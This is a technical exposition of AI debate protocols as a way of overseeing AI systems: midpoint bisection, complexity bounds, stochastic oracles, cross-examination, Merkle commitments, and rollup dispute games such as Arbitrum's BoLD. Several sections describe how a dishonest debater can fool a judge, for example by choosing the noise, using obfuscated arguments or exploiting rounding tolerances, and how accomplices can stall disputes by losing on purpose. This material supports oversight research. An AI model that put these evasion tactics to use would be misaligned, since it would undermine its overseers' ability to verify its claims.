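Bob can also finish sooner than Alice, although he does about as much work. Alice has to carry out her steps in order, since each state depends on the one before. At a billion steps a second, a run of 2^60 steps would take her 37 years. If she names the states that divide this run into 2^20 equal stretches, Bob can give each stretch to a different computer, and each finishes its 2^40 steps in 18 minutes.

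Neither debater can play honestly by running the machine for 2^100 steps. Some machines have a shortcut. For example, the machine from the sixteen-step debate, started at 0, is in state (3^t − 1)/2 mod 17 after t steps, which can be computed for t = 2^100 with 100 squarings. But the judge can do the same arithmetic, so she doesn't need a debate.

Unless P equals PSPACE, some problems in PSPACE have no debate protocol in which both honest debaters run in polynomial time. If both honest strategies took polynomial time, anyone could play them against each other, apply the judge's rule and read off the correct answer in polynomial time. Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, makes the same observation about proofs with a single prover. Polynomial-time debaters can still save the judge work.

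### When the machine makes choices

If the machine is nondeterministic, Alice computes little as long as she has a path to defend, but Bob has to find a half that has no path. An ordinary search takes him time exponential in S, and Savitch's procedure takes even longer. A short run doesn't help him much, because 60 steps with two options each allow up to 2^60 paths.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by having Alice first write out a witness, here the list of choices the machine should make. Once the choices are fixed, the rest of the run is deterministic, and Bob again needs about T steps. In the jug puzzle, Alice would list her moves, and Bob would carry them out instead of working out the distances between all 24 pairs of amounts. He would only have to show that her route fails, not that no route exists.

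The witness has to be short enough to write down, so this doesn't work for a run with 2^60 choices. The bound on the debaters' time also assumes that Alice already has the witness, and finding one can take far longer than checking it.

### Theorem 5.1

For deterministic machines, Theorem 5.1 of the 2023 paper puts the costs together. Let L be any problem that an oracle Turing machine decides in time T using memory S, where both may grow with the length of the input. Then there is a debate protocol that decides L deterministically, in which

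- each honest debater runs in time O(T log T),
- the judge runs in time O(S log T), and
- the judge asks the oracle O(1) questions, meaning a fixed number that doesn't grow with T.

The protocol is midpoint bisection, and the fixed number is one. The debaters' computation has an extra factor of log T because the machine's head position takes up to log T bits to write down, and they must update it at each simulated step.

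"Deterministically" means that the honest side wins every time. The definition requires this even when the opponent has unlimited time, so a dishonest Alice may compute for 2^T steps. The extra computing does not help her, because no midpoint makes both halves of a false claim true.

In the theorem, each question a debater puts to the oracle counts as one step. When the oracle stands for human judgement, this assumes the debaters can predict a person's answers. Bob can lose the debate through one wrong prediction. For example, suppose the lawyer would object only to clause 700 of the 1,024-clause law. Alice falsely claims that the lawyer would object to none, and correctly gives the number of objections up to clause 512 as zero. Bob wrongly expects the lawyer to object to clause 300, so he disputes the first half. The debate ends at clause 300, the lawyer finds nothing wrong with it, and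 Alice wins.

If Bob predicts each answer correctly 99.9% of the time, independently, he gets all 1,024 right with a probability of only 36%. Not every mistake is fatal, since a wrong prediction about clause 900 would not have misled him here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it as an open problem whether debaters can manage with an approximately correct oracle. (They have a separate protocol for judgements that vary at random.)

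### A Bob who guesses

Suppose that Bob can't run the machine at all and tosses a coin in every round. If Alice's claim is false, at least one half of it is false, so the coin picks a false half with probability at least 1/2. After log₂ T rounds, the chance that he has always picked a false half is at least

(1/2)^(log₂ T) = 1/T.

If her opponent picks at random, Alice can limit his chance of winning to exactly 1/T by giving an account with a single false step, because only one sequence of picks leads to that step.

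An honest Alice never loses a debate about a true claim, so if Bob wins even once, the judge knows that the claim is false. Bob can therefore keep trying, and on average he needs T debates to win one. The probability that he wins at least once is about 63% after T debates and 95% after about 3T debates. But the judge checks one step in each debate, and with T steps of work she could have run the machine herself.

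Bob can also do better than random guessing without being reliable. The table gives his chance of winning when Alice has made one false step, assuming he picks the right half with the same probability in every round.

| Chance of the right half, per round | Chance of winning, 20 rounds | Chance of winning, 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 10^18 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.2% |
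| 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

If Bob can run only part of the computation, he can guess in the early rounds and compute in the later ones. In a dispute about 2^60 steps, if he can run only 2^40, he chooses by coin toss for the first 20 rounds and computes the correct choices after that. He wins about one debate in a million, so on average he runs about 2^60 steps to win once, as many as running the whole computation would take.

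An honest Bob has to guess which half is false when he faces an obfuscated argument, a false argument in which neither debater can find the error. The ICML talk by Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this case as future work. It doesn't arise in Theorem 5.1, where Bob can run the machine and so can always find a false half.

### Proofs without an opponent

Interactive proofs have a single untrusted prover and no opposing debater. In the original proofs that IP = PSPACE, the prover's running time was about 2^(S²), according to Kalai (2018) in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*. Later researchers looked for provers that run in time polynomial in T.

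The prover in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts much as Alice does, by naming intermediate states that divide the run into stretches. If the claim is false, at least one stretch is false, but a verifier who checked a random one would probably miss it. So the prover also sends checksums, which are short summaries computed from the states. Either these conflict with the real states in many places, or they commit the prover to one version of the states, which must contain a false stretch. In the second case, a further round produces a test that this version fails. In both cases, the real states end up far from passing all the tests, and a small random sample is likely to reveal this.

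Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared their judge's time with a single-prover bound of S² times a power of log T. That bound comes from *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016). Goldreich's survey, which the 2023 paper cites, states a slightly weaker bound. For a polynomial-time computation that uses less than √n memory, the verifier takes about n + S² · n^δ time for any constant δ > 0, but the number of rounds grows exponentially as δ shrinks. When T is polynomial in n, even a small power of n eventually exceeds every power of log T, so the comparison slightly understates the advantage of debate.

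The single-prover results have improved since, mainly by handling longer runs. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended the range after nearly ten years without progress, and the 2026 protocol extends it again, to runs of n^O(log n) steps. The other recent result in the table, *More Verifier Efficient Interactive Protocols for Bounded Space* (Cook, 2023), reduces the verifier's time but increases the prover's. In the table, poly means "some polynomial in", and the entries for Goldreich's and Cook's bounds leave out logarithmic factors.

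| Protocol | Honest prover or debater | Verifier or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint debate | T log T | S log T |
| Reingold and colleagues, as Goldreich states it | poly(n) | n + S² · n^δ |
| Berger and colleagues | T · poly(n) | S · poly(n) |
| Chen and colleagues | poly(T) | poly(S, 2^√(log T)) |
| Cook | 2^O(S) | S log T + n |

The 2026 bound is only some polynomial in S, so it doesn't settle Goldreich's question of whether S² can be reduced to S for an efficient prover. Cook's verifier is about as fast as the judge in a debate. His prover's time is no obstacle in theory if the machine runs for about 2^S steps, since 2^O(S) is then polynomial in T. But if a machine with 1,000 bits of memory stops after a million steps, the prover could need time exponential in the number of bits, while Alice needs only about a million steps.

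None of these single-prover protocols allows an oracle, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can cover every computation that uses one. If the oracle's answers are unpredictable and the result depends on every one, the verifier has to check them all. The paper gives protocols for two special cases. In the first, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. In the second, the computation is robust, meaning its result doesn't change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers do, so the verifier can check just a sample of them.

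The review of the law is not robust, because a single bad clause changes the result. A lawyer who read 100 of the 1,024 clauses at random would miss that clause about 90% of the time, but Bob, if he is competent, will lead her to it.

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate assumes two AI models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Theorem 5.1 doesn't need equal ability, since its honest side beats an opponent with unlimited time. It does need an honest side that can carry out the computation and plays to win. If Bob doesn't meet both requirements, he may do no better than the guesser.

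### What realistic debaters can settle

Debaters with realistic computing power can therefore use midpoint bisection on computations they can run themselves. A person checking one step a minute can check 480 in a working day. Debaters whose computers run a billion steps a second can run 2^50 steps in 13 days, and 50 rounds of debate then let that person judge the result. The states must be short enough for the judge to read. The machine must be deterministic, or Alice must be able to write out its choices. The debaters must also predict any human judgements correctly.

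An honest debater may be unable to defend efficiently even a computation short enough for it to run. The 2023 theorems apply to computations that a person could verify by reading the whole record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that very powerful AI systems may carry out polynomial-time computations that have no such record, and they leave open whether an honest debater can defend the results efficiently.

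## Computations with random steps

A deterministic machine has only one correct state at each step, so an honest debater can check a claimed midpoint. If some steps are random, two honest runs of the same machine can end in different states. Irving and colleagues described how a dishonest Alice can exploit this in midpoint bisection by choosing the noise so that every step is plausible, although the final result is extremely improbable.

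### A walk that only goes up

Suppose a counter starts at 0, and at each step a fair coin moves it up by one (heads) or down by one (tails). After 100 steps, it is within 20 of 0 about 96% of the time. Alice claims it ended at 100.

Alice names 50 as the value at step 50. Bob disputes the second half, and Alice names 75 as the value at step 75. After seven rounds they are left with a single step, say from 87 to 88. The judge knows that a coin can come up heads, so she rules for Alice. If Bob had disputed other halves, the judge would have seen a different step, but it would also have gone up by one.

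The counter ends at 100 only if it gets 100 heads in a row, which has probability 2^-100, less than 1 in 10^30. Bob knows the claim is absurd, but neither half of it is false, because each describes something the counter can do.

The judge can't fix this by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses has probability 2^-100, including the one an honest Alice would report. But some final values can be reached by far more sequences than others. Only one sequence ends at 100, while about 10^29 end at 0, which gives 0 a probability of 8%. Bisection follows a single sequence, so the judge learns nothing about the others.

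The debaters could argue about probabilities instead of a run. Each configuration would then list the probability of each value the counter might have. This list changes deterministically, because each new probability is the average of the old probabilities of the two neighbouring values. The list needs at most 201 entries here, but it would need 2^1000 for a machine with 1,000-bit configurations.

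Irving and colleagues considered two ways for an honest Bob to expose a misleading run. One is to point to a quantity that behaves implausibly, such as the number of heads. This works for the counter, but they doubted that such a quantity always exists. Suppose a simulated reservoir floods in one run out of 10,000, and only when a few ordinary showers fall in an unlucky order. Alice can present a run that ends in a flood even though the total rainfall and everything else the judge might check look normal.

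Bob could also show the judge a second, equally plausible run in which the reservoir doesn't flood. But if an honest Alice presented a run with a dry summer, a dishonest Bob could do the same to her by showing an equally plausible run with a flood.

### Fixing the coin tosses in advance

Bisection still works on a computation with random steps if the question includes the results of all the tosses, known as the random seed, because the machine is then deterministic. For this reason, the 2018 paper treats stochastic simulation as compatible with its PSPACE theorem. But Irving and his co-authors thought that practical debaters probably couldn't learn the resulting game, especially if the environment is chaotic. A debater may know a lot about how reservoirs usually behave but be unable to say what happens under one particular seed, because a single wrong toss early on can change everything that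 follows.

Alice must not choose the seed, since she would choose 100 heads. The judge can draw it, or the debaters can generate it together. For each toss, Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.83 and 0.46 give 0.29. If either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the result is uniformly random too, so one honest debater is enough. If Alice hears Bob's number first, she can choose hers to get any result she wants.

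The toss counts as heads if the result is at most 0.5. The rule for a step is now public, and the judge can check it. If the number for step 88 is 0.71 and Alice claims that the counter rose at that step, she loses.

This takes one random number per toss, which is too many for a run of 2^60 steps. A short seed can replace them. Noam Nisan showed in 1992 how to stretch a seed of O(S log T) bits into T bits that look random to any machine with memory S. The seed is therefore as long as the midpoint debate, up to a constant factor.

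### When nobody knows the probabilities

The judge can check a coin toss because she knows that heads has probability 1/2. She doesn't know the corresponding probability for a human judgement. For example, a lawyer might object to a clause three times out of four, depending on her mood and what she read that morning, and the judge could learn this only by asking her repeatedly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) model human judgement as a stochastic oracle, which answers each query with an independent random yes or no.

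In their protocol, Alice claims that the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3. If she is wrong, the probability is below 1/3, since the protocol covers only problems without cases in between. The debaters go through the run in order, producing one bit of its record in each of T rounds:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits on which it depends.
2. Each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part.
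3. If the result is at most Alice's stated probability, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice has broken the rules, for instance by misstating the probability.

If Bob stops, the judge samples the disputed step by asking the oracle the same question many times. She rules for Alice if the frequency of 1s is close enough to the stated probability, and otherwise for Bob. If Bob never stops, the last bit of the run decides the debate.

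In the review of research on caffeine and learning, Alice might leave out a study and state a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob stops there, a group of human raters answers the question, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

Alice cannot choose the noise, because she commits to a probability before she learns the random number. Bob does not help himself by stopping just because a bit has gone against him. If Alice's probability was accurate, the sample will almost certainly confirm it and she will win at once.

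### Small errors and the Lipschitz condition

Sampling can't measure a probability exactly, so Alice can misstate her probabilities slightly without being caught. These small errors can add up. If she claims that a fair coin has a 51% chance of heads, her claim implies that the counter will average 20,000 after a million steps, instead of 0. With a fair coin, the standard deviation is only 1,000.

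Brown-Cohen et al. therefore require the machine to be K-Lipschitz. This means that replacing the oracle with another whose probability of answering 1 differs by at most δ on every question changes the probability that the machine outputs 1 by less than K·δ. Any machine that runs for T steps satisfies this for some K proportional to T, but the protocol is useful only if K is much smaller than T.

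Some machines come close to the worst case. One is the machine that approves a law if a lawyer objects to none of its 1,024 clauses. If the law is fine but the lawyer objects to each clause by mistake with a small probability δ, the machine wrongly rejects the law with probability close to 1,024·δ, so K is 1,024. K is much smaller for a machine that checks whether most of 1,024 studies are sound, when raters call each one sound with probability 2/3. These probabilities have to fall by about 1/6 to reverse the result, so K is below 6, and it stays below 6 for any larger number of studies.

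Theorem 6.2 states that for a K-Lipschitz machine that runs for T steps and asks questions of length l,

- each honest debater runs in time O(K² T log T),
- the judge runs in time O(K² + l log T) and asks the oracle O(K²) questions, and
- Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if she is honest and the answer is "yes", and at most 2/5 if the answer is "no" and Bob is honest.

If K is constant, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the run. The gap between 3/5 and 2/5 is enough because the debaters can repeat the debate, and the majority result of about 130 debates has less than a 1% chance of being wrong.

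The proof sets d = 150K and uses three tolerances. An honest Alice samples each step often enough that her estimate is within 1/(8d) of the true probability. The judge rules against her if the sample is off by 1/(4d) or more. Bob stops only if his estimate differs from hers by at least 1/(2d). The gaps between the tolerances leave room for everyone's sampling errors, so an honest Alice rarely fails the judge's test and an honest Bob rarely stops without good reason. He will almost certainly catch any error of 3/(4d) or more. The smaller errors he does not catch shift the final probability by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

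The thresholds then follow by arithmetic. An honest Alice starts with a probability of at least 2/3. Her own estimates lower it by at most 1/150, and allowing for unlucky samples multiplies the rest by at least (49/50)², which leaves more than 0.63. A dishonest Alice starts with at most 1/3 and gains at most 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, for a total of at most 2/5.

The constants are large. With K = 1, the judge takes 192 · d² · log 100 samples, or about 20 million. The Lean version of the proof uses different constants and takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters. The paper advises readers to trust the Lean constants where the two differ. With either set of constants, the number of samples grows as K², so the protocol saves human judgement on long runs only if K grows more slowly than √T. For the law with 1,024 clauses, asking about every clause would take much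 less human judgement.

### Why the protocol gives up bisection

Alice can't name the midpoint of a run at the start of the debate, because the debaters haven't generated the run yet. If she named one anyway, she would again be choosing the noise.

Alice and Bob could draw all T random numbers first and then bisect the computation, as they do with coin tosses. But this fails when they have to estimate the probabilities. Suppose that at each step Alice honestly estimates 0.750 and Bob honestly estimates 0.751. They get different bits whenever the random number falls between the two estimates, which happens about 1,000 times in a million steps. After the first disagreement their runs may have nothing in common, so Bob can't tell an honest midpoint from a false one.

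A dishonest Alice would also see the random numbers before she states any probabilities. With K = 1, the judge tolerates errors of up to 1/600, so Alice could choose the bit at about 3,300 of a million steps. The Lipschitz condition doesn't cover this, since it limits the effect of probabilities she states before she sees the numbers.

The 2023 protocol therefore takes T rounds, whereas debating a deterministic computation takes only log₂ T. The debaters have to write out the whole run, but the judge reads only the step at which Bob stopped, because the rules allow cross-examination, which lets her look up single places in the record.

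### Shorter debates about noisy computations

If every question has a clearly more common answer, the debaters can remove the noise. Chen and colleagues, in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose that three in four lawyers share an opinion on each of the 1,024 clauses. If 101 lawyers vote on each clause, the majority will match the more common opinion on every clause with a probability above 99%. The debaters can treat these majorities as fixed answers and bisect in ten rounds, after which the judge consults 101 lawyers about one clause. The method fails for clauses on which lawyers split evenly, because the majority is then equally likely to go either way.

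Noise is also manageable if it is always small. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so two honest runs of a neural network can differ slightly. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) settles disputes about such runs by repeated splitting. A provider runs the network and a challenger reruns it. The provider divides the computation into N parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output differs from the rerun by more than a set tolerance. They repeat this on the chosen part until one operation remains, which takes about log_N(T) rounds for a computation of T operations. The referee checks the result of that operation against the largest rounding error that the arithmetic allows, or a small committee votes on it using tighter tolerances based on measurements of real hardware.

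This could let a provider use Alice's trick of choosing the noise, by adding a small permitted error to every operation. Yao and his co-authors attacked their own system this way on four models. The attacks never succeeded against the measured tolerances, which for transformers were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical limits. With the theoretical limits alone, up to 2.4% succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B. This evidence is experimental, covers only particular attacks, and depends on honest runs staying close together, which runs of the coin-tossing counter don't do.

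The alternative is to make every run exactly repeatable. In *Verde* (2025), a referee compares hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, to narrow a dispute about a model's training to one training step and then to one operation. Changing a single bit changes the hash, so two honest trainers must produce exactly the same results. Yao and colleagues object that this means giving up the chip makers' optimised software and redesigning much of the parallel arithmetic.

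Two recent protocols for AI debate return to a logarithmic number of rounds and let the debaters be uncertain. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob assigns probabilities to the parts of Alice's argument, and she picks a part whose probability she says is wrong. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob picks a part at random, with weights that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each part. If Alice's claim is false, he catches her with probability at least ρ^-d, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how easily errors in the parts can change the conclusion.

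When a run is split into halves, both halves have to be true, so ρ = 2. With log₂ T levels the guarantee is then 1/T, the same as if Bob tossed a coin in every round. The protocol does much better when conclusions rest on clear majorities. If Alice says that two thirds of the parts support her claim, ρ is 4 however many parts there are. With two levels of 1,024 parts each, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/16, although the argument has about a million parts at the bottom.

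In both protocols, the uncertainty is about which parts of the argument are true. Both guarantees assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so they don't cover the lawyer who changes her mind.

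## Computations whose state is too large to read

A judge can also be unable to check a deterministic computation because its states are too large to read. The configurations in the examples so far fit on a page or in 1,000 bits. But a weather model may store a billion numbers, one for each cell of a grid around the earth. A language model with eight billion parameters has about 96 gigabytes of state during training, of which 32 are for the parameters, at four bytes each, and 64 are for the running averages that the usual training method keeps.

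In a midpoint debate about a computation that takes T steps and uses S cells of memory, the judge's time grows as S log T. A machine needs at least S steps to fill S cells, so S is never much larger than T. If the two are close, the judge could run the whole computation in less time than it would take her to read the debate.

But most steps use only a small part of the state. Suppose each cell's next value in the weather model depends on its own current value and those of its six neighbours. To check one new value, the judge needs eight numbers out of the two billion in the states before and after the step. Her difficulty is making sure the debaters show her the right eight.

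### Looking up single places in a full record

In a debate with cross-examination, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it in their 2023 paper, the judge can look up individual places in the debaters' text instead of reading all of it. She and the debaters can also question independent copies of either debater, and these copies cannot communicate with each other.

Looking things up is enough for a protocol with three moves:

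1. Alice writes out the whole run.
2. Bob names one place where he says she made an error, and lists the earlier places that it depends on.
3. The judge reads those places and checks the value that Alice gave.

A million-step run of the weather model contains 10^15 numbers. Bob needs 50 bits to name one of them, and the judge then reads eight numbers.

If Alice's result is wrong, her record contains a first wrong number. Everything that number depends on comes earlier and is correct, so the number doesn't follow from the values before it, and Bob wins by naming its position. He finds it by running the model himself and comparing his numbers with hers. If Alice's record is correct, every number in it passes the check.

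Theorem 5.3 of the paper bounds the running times of the debaters and the judge for an oracle machine that runs for T steps and asks questions of l bits. Each honest debater needs time O(T log T). The judge needs time O(l log T) and asks the oracle a fixed number of questions. The judge's bound does not include the size of the state, but it does include l because the disputed step may be a question to the oracle. The judge then has to look up every bit of the question, each at an address of up to log T bits. If the question is whether a complete weather map looks plausible to a forecaster, l is as large as the state, and somebody still has to look at the whole map.

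In the weather model, anyone can work out which seven numbers a value depends on. On a Turing machine, the dependencies vary with the run, because the head may return to a cell many times. Suppose the machine writes 1 in cell 9 at step 40, overwrites it with 0 at step 70 and reads the cell at step 100. A dishonest Bob could say that step 100 depends on step 40, which would make Alice's correct record look wrong. The published rules have Bob list the dependencies, and the proof assumes his list is right. Alice can protect herself if she records the head's position at every step and may answer Bob once. She points to step 70, and the judge sees that the machine wrote to cell 9 after step 40. This rule doesn't hurt an honest Bob who names the first error in the record, since everything before it is correct.

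At four bytes per number, the record of a million steps of the weather model takes up four petabytes. The debaters can avoid most of this by repeatedly halving the run first. Alice names 20 midpoints of four gigabytes each, or 80 gigabytes in all, and the judge reads none of them. When one step is left, Bob names a cell whose new value is wrong, which takes 30 bits, and the judge reads the eight numbers.

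Alice can't write out a full record of a run of 2^60 steps, but she could answer questions about single places in it. If the judge questioned only one copy of Alice, she could invent answers that fit together. For example, if the judge asked for a value and then for the seven values it depends on, she could make up seven that produce it. Independent copies can't do this, because no copy knows what the judge has asked the others, so they all have to answer from one version of the record. With a language model, the judge can run several copies or remove the earlier messages from the model's context. An honest model's copies must also agree with each other, which is hard if its steps are random.

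Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination to AI debate in 2020. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cross-examination extends debate between unlimited debaters to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a machine can check in exponential time, given suitable evidence. The earlier proof that debates can't go beyond PSPACE doesn't apply, because it assumes that each speaker has heard everything said so far.

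### How few bits a judge can read

In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work by how many bits she reads instead of how long she takes. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge can read and still always rule correctly. The transcript can be any length, and the debaters can use unlimited computation.

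The main tool is the gate-by-gate move from the debate about formulas. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others, and for a circuit of m gates the move requires the judge to read log₂ m + 3 bits. The debaters can also apply the move directly to a circuit that answers the question. If Alice's answer is false, Bob can always name a gate that fails the judge's test or an output gate that contradicts her claim, for the same reason that he can find an error in a false record of the weather model.

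A circuit can check whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s using 999,999 gates, each of which tests whether two bits differ. The judge reads 23 bits in total, with 20 to identify one gate and 3 for that gate's two inputs and its output.

No other protocol would let her read many fewer bits. Each bit she reads has two possible values and can send her to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 19 bits can reach at most 2^19 − 1 places, or about 524,000. Flipping any bit of the string changes the answer, so she must be able to reach all million bits, which requires reading at least 20. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that randomness hardly helps, since a judge who picks places at random and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits of such a problem, where n is the length of the question.

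If the circuit is shallow, the debaters don't need to write out its gates. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0 and the last gate is an "and". If she is right, one of its inputs must be 0, and she names it. If an "or" gate produces that input, Bob names an input of this gate that he says is 1, and so on until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads one bit per level and then that bit of the question. The judge has little to read for a circuit with 20 levels but a lot for a long simulation, whose circuit may have as many levels as the simulation has steps.

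A circuit that directly answers a PSPACE problem may be exponentially large. The debaters therefore hold an ordinary debate first, for example by midpoint bisection, and then debate the judge's ruling gate by gate, since a polynomial-size circuit can compute it. The judge reads a number of bits logarithmic in the size of this circuit, which is O(log n).

The full theorem is that the problems with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems a machine can solve in polynomial memory when given advice, a string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question. The proof that nothing outside the class qualifies uses the advice to describe the judge. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits can reach fewer than n^a places, so the advice can contain a table of everything she might do. The debaters can skip any round in which she never reads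 anything, because the honest debater can imagine a reply from the opponent and continue with a strategy that works against every reply. The remaining debate has polynomial length, so a machine can evaluate it in polynomial memory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that a judge needs about 20 queries for a million-bit question "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". Their proof gives a somewhat larger number, because it depends on the size of the circuit that replaces the judge. If n is the question's length in bits, she reads 43 bits when that circuit has n² gates and 63 when it has n³, both tiny compared with the question.

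Proving that a problem needs many more bits would be hard. If some problem in NP required log₂ n + 6 bits, then no circuit with fewer than 8n gates could solve it. The best such lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

The theorem assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and know the judge's circuit. The paper lists as open problems whether logarithmic reading is still possible when the debaters have limited computing power or when the judge is an opaque language model. The judge also has to trust that the transcript doesn't change while she consults it. If Alice stores the four-petabyte transcript for the judge and can change it after Bob names a gate, Alice can repair that gate and put the error elsewhere.

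### Committing to a state with a short hash

Alice can commit to her record without handing it over. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which for SHA-256 is 32 bytes long. Because there are far more files than strings of this length, some different files must have the same hash, but the method assumes that nobody can find such a pair, called a collision. If Alice posts the hash of a state and later produces a different state, the judge can hash the new state and see that the hashes don't match.

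If Alice hashed the whole state at once, the judge would need all of it to check any part. A Merkle tree avoids this. Alice cuts the state into blocks, hashes each one, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. She posts only the root. To reveal a block later, she sends the block and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the judge recomputes the root and compares it with the one she posted. For a state of 137 gigabytes, which is 2^32 blocks of 32 bytes, she sends 32 neighbouring hashes, or about one kilobyte.

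The judge can use the same kilobyte to check a step that changes the block. Suppose the state has four blocks, A, B, C and D, and a step turns C into C'. Alice supplies C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B, so the judge never sees A, B or D themselves. The judge combines the three and checks that the result matches the old root, which both sides accept. The judge then computes C' and combines it with the same two hashes to get the root that the new state must have. Alice loses if she posted a different root.

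*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) studies a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to several servers. She can find the right answer if at least one server is honest, an approach called refereed delegation. When two servers disagree about the result, she asks both for a hash of their state halfway through. If the hashes match, the servers' runs first diverge in the second half, and otherwise in the first. She then halves that part in the same way. For a computation of T steps, log₂ T such questions lead her to a single step where the hashes match before it and differ after it. The servers open only the memory cells that the step uses, and she carries out the step herself to see which server is right.

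For a computation of 2^60 steps with 137 gigabytes of memory, each server posts 60 midpoint hashes, or 1,920 bytes. If Alice named the midpoints in full, she would write 8.2 terabytes.

In midpoint bisection, Bob has to judge each midpoint and may pick the wrong half. A client who has hashes from both servers doesn't have to make this judgement, because a simple program can compare them. If only Alice provides hashes, Bob still picks the halves, but he can no longer run the machine from her midpoint, because he can't recover a state from its hash. He can only compare her hash with the hash of his own state at that step, and pick the half as he did in the sixteen-step debate.

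Hashing also weakens the guarantee of Theorem 5.1, because an opponent with unlimited computing power could find two states with the same hash and show the judge whichever was more useful.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's later article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes Quin, a prototype that applies the method to ordinary Windows programs. They tested it on commercial cloud servers and found it efficient for both the client and the servers. The article also gives a one-round protocol for problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. This protocol doesn't rely on hash collisions being hard to find, so it works, with a small probability of error, even against servers with unlimited computing power.

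### Disputes about blockchain transactions

The best-known systems that use this method are optimistic rollups. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a shared record kept by many computers, which all repeat every computation, so computing there is expensive. A rollup executes transactions elsewhere and posts the transactions and a hash of the resulting state on Ethereum. Ethereum accepts this hash unless somebody disputes it in time. If somebody does, a smart contract (a program that runs on Ethereum) acts as the judge. In October 2024, the rollup Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion of assets that users had moved there from Ethereum, which a thief could withdraw if Ethereum accepted a false state.

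Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024), in *BoLD*, describe the dispute game that Arbitrum deployed in 2020 and say that it differs little from the method of Canetti and co-authors. The game is midpoint bisection with hashes in place of states, and the player defending the claim must give a proof of the last step that the smart contract can check. To save rounds, the deployed version divides each stretch into more than two parts. The players take turns, and each message picks one part of the other player's last division and divides it further.

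A losing player may stop answering, so Arbitrum gave each player a clock, as in chess. A player's clock runs during their turns, and they lose if it runs out. The moves take several hours, but an attacker might keep an honest player's messages off Ethereum. Arbitrum's designers assume that attackers can do this for about a week in total, so each clock starts with slightly more than a week. A single dispute can therefore last about two weeks if the attacker lets their own clock run out and blocks the honest player's messages during that player's turns.

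A group of attackers could cause much longer delays because Arbitrum allowed each participant only one dispute at a time. Suppose one attacker posts a false claim and nine accomplices post the correct one. If the attackers can influence the order of play, the first attacker disputes with each accomplice in turn, and each accomplice loses on purpose, as slowly as possible. This can delay the result for about 20 of these week-long periods before an honest player gets a turn. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, describes the same weakness in the first protocol of Cartesi, another rollup. Arbitrum dealt with it by admitting only a fixed list of participants, a little over ten well-known parties.

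Running all the disputes at once would prevent the delay, but each honest participant would then have to put up a deposit and play against every attacker. Honest participants can't rely on a stranger who has posted the correct claim, because the stranger may be working with the attackers and plan to lose on purpose.

BoLD, which replaced this game, prevents accomplices from making a correct claim lose. Participants commit to the run's whole history by posting the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the hashes of all its states. To split a claim, a player reveals the two hashes just below the root, which cover the two halves of the run. Unless someone finds a collision, only one pair of hashes fits a given root. So a correct claim can be split only into correct halves, and any honest player can take over from an accomplice who stops playing. The honest side needs to post the correct claim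 only once.

Each claim, rather than each player, has a clock. The clock runs while no rival claim contradicts the claim. The claim also gets credit for the time its two halves have gone unopposed, using whichever half has less. It wins when its total reaches the challenge period, which Arbitrum's technical documentation, *BoLD*, gives as 6.4 days. Posting more false claims doesn't lengthen this period. Alvarez and colleagues prove that a dispute takes at most two challenge periods with any number of attackers, provided that messages are blocked for no longer than the assumed week.

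The whole game can cover up to 2^68 steps, so hashing every state would be far too slow. The players narrow the dispute in three stages. They first find the Arbitrum block (a batch of transactions) they disagree on, then a stretch of about eight million instructions within it, then a single instruction. The sizes below assume hashes of 32 bytes.

| Stage | Length of one step | Most steps | List of hashes | Deposit (ETH) |
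|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1 block | 2^26 | 2.1 GB | 3,600 |
| Big steps | 2^23 instructions | 2^19 | 17 MB | 555 |
| Small steps | 1 instruction | 2^23 | 268 MB | 79 |

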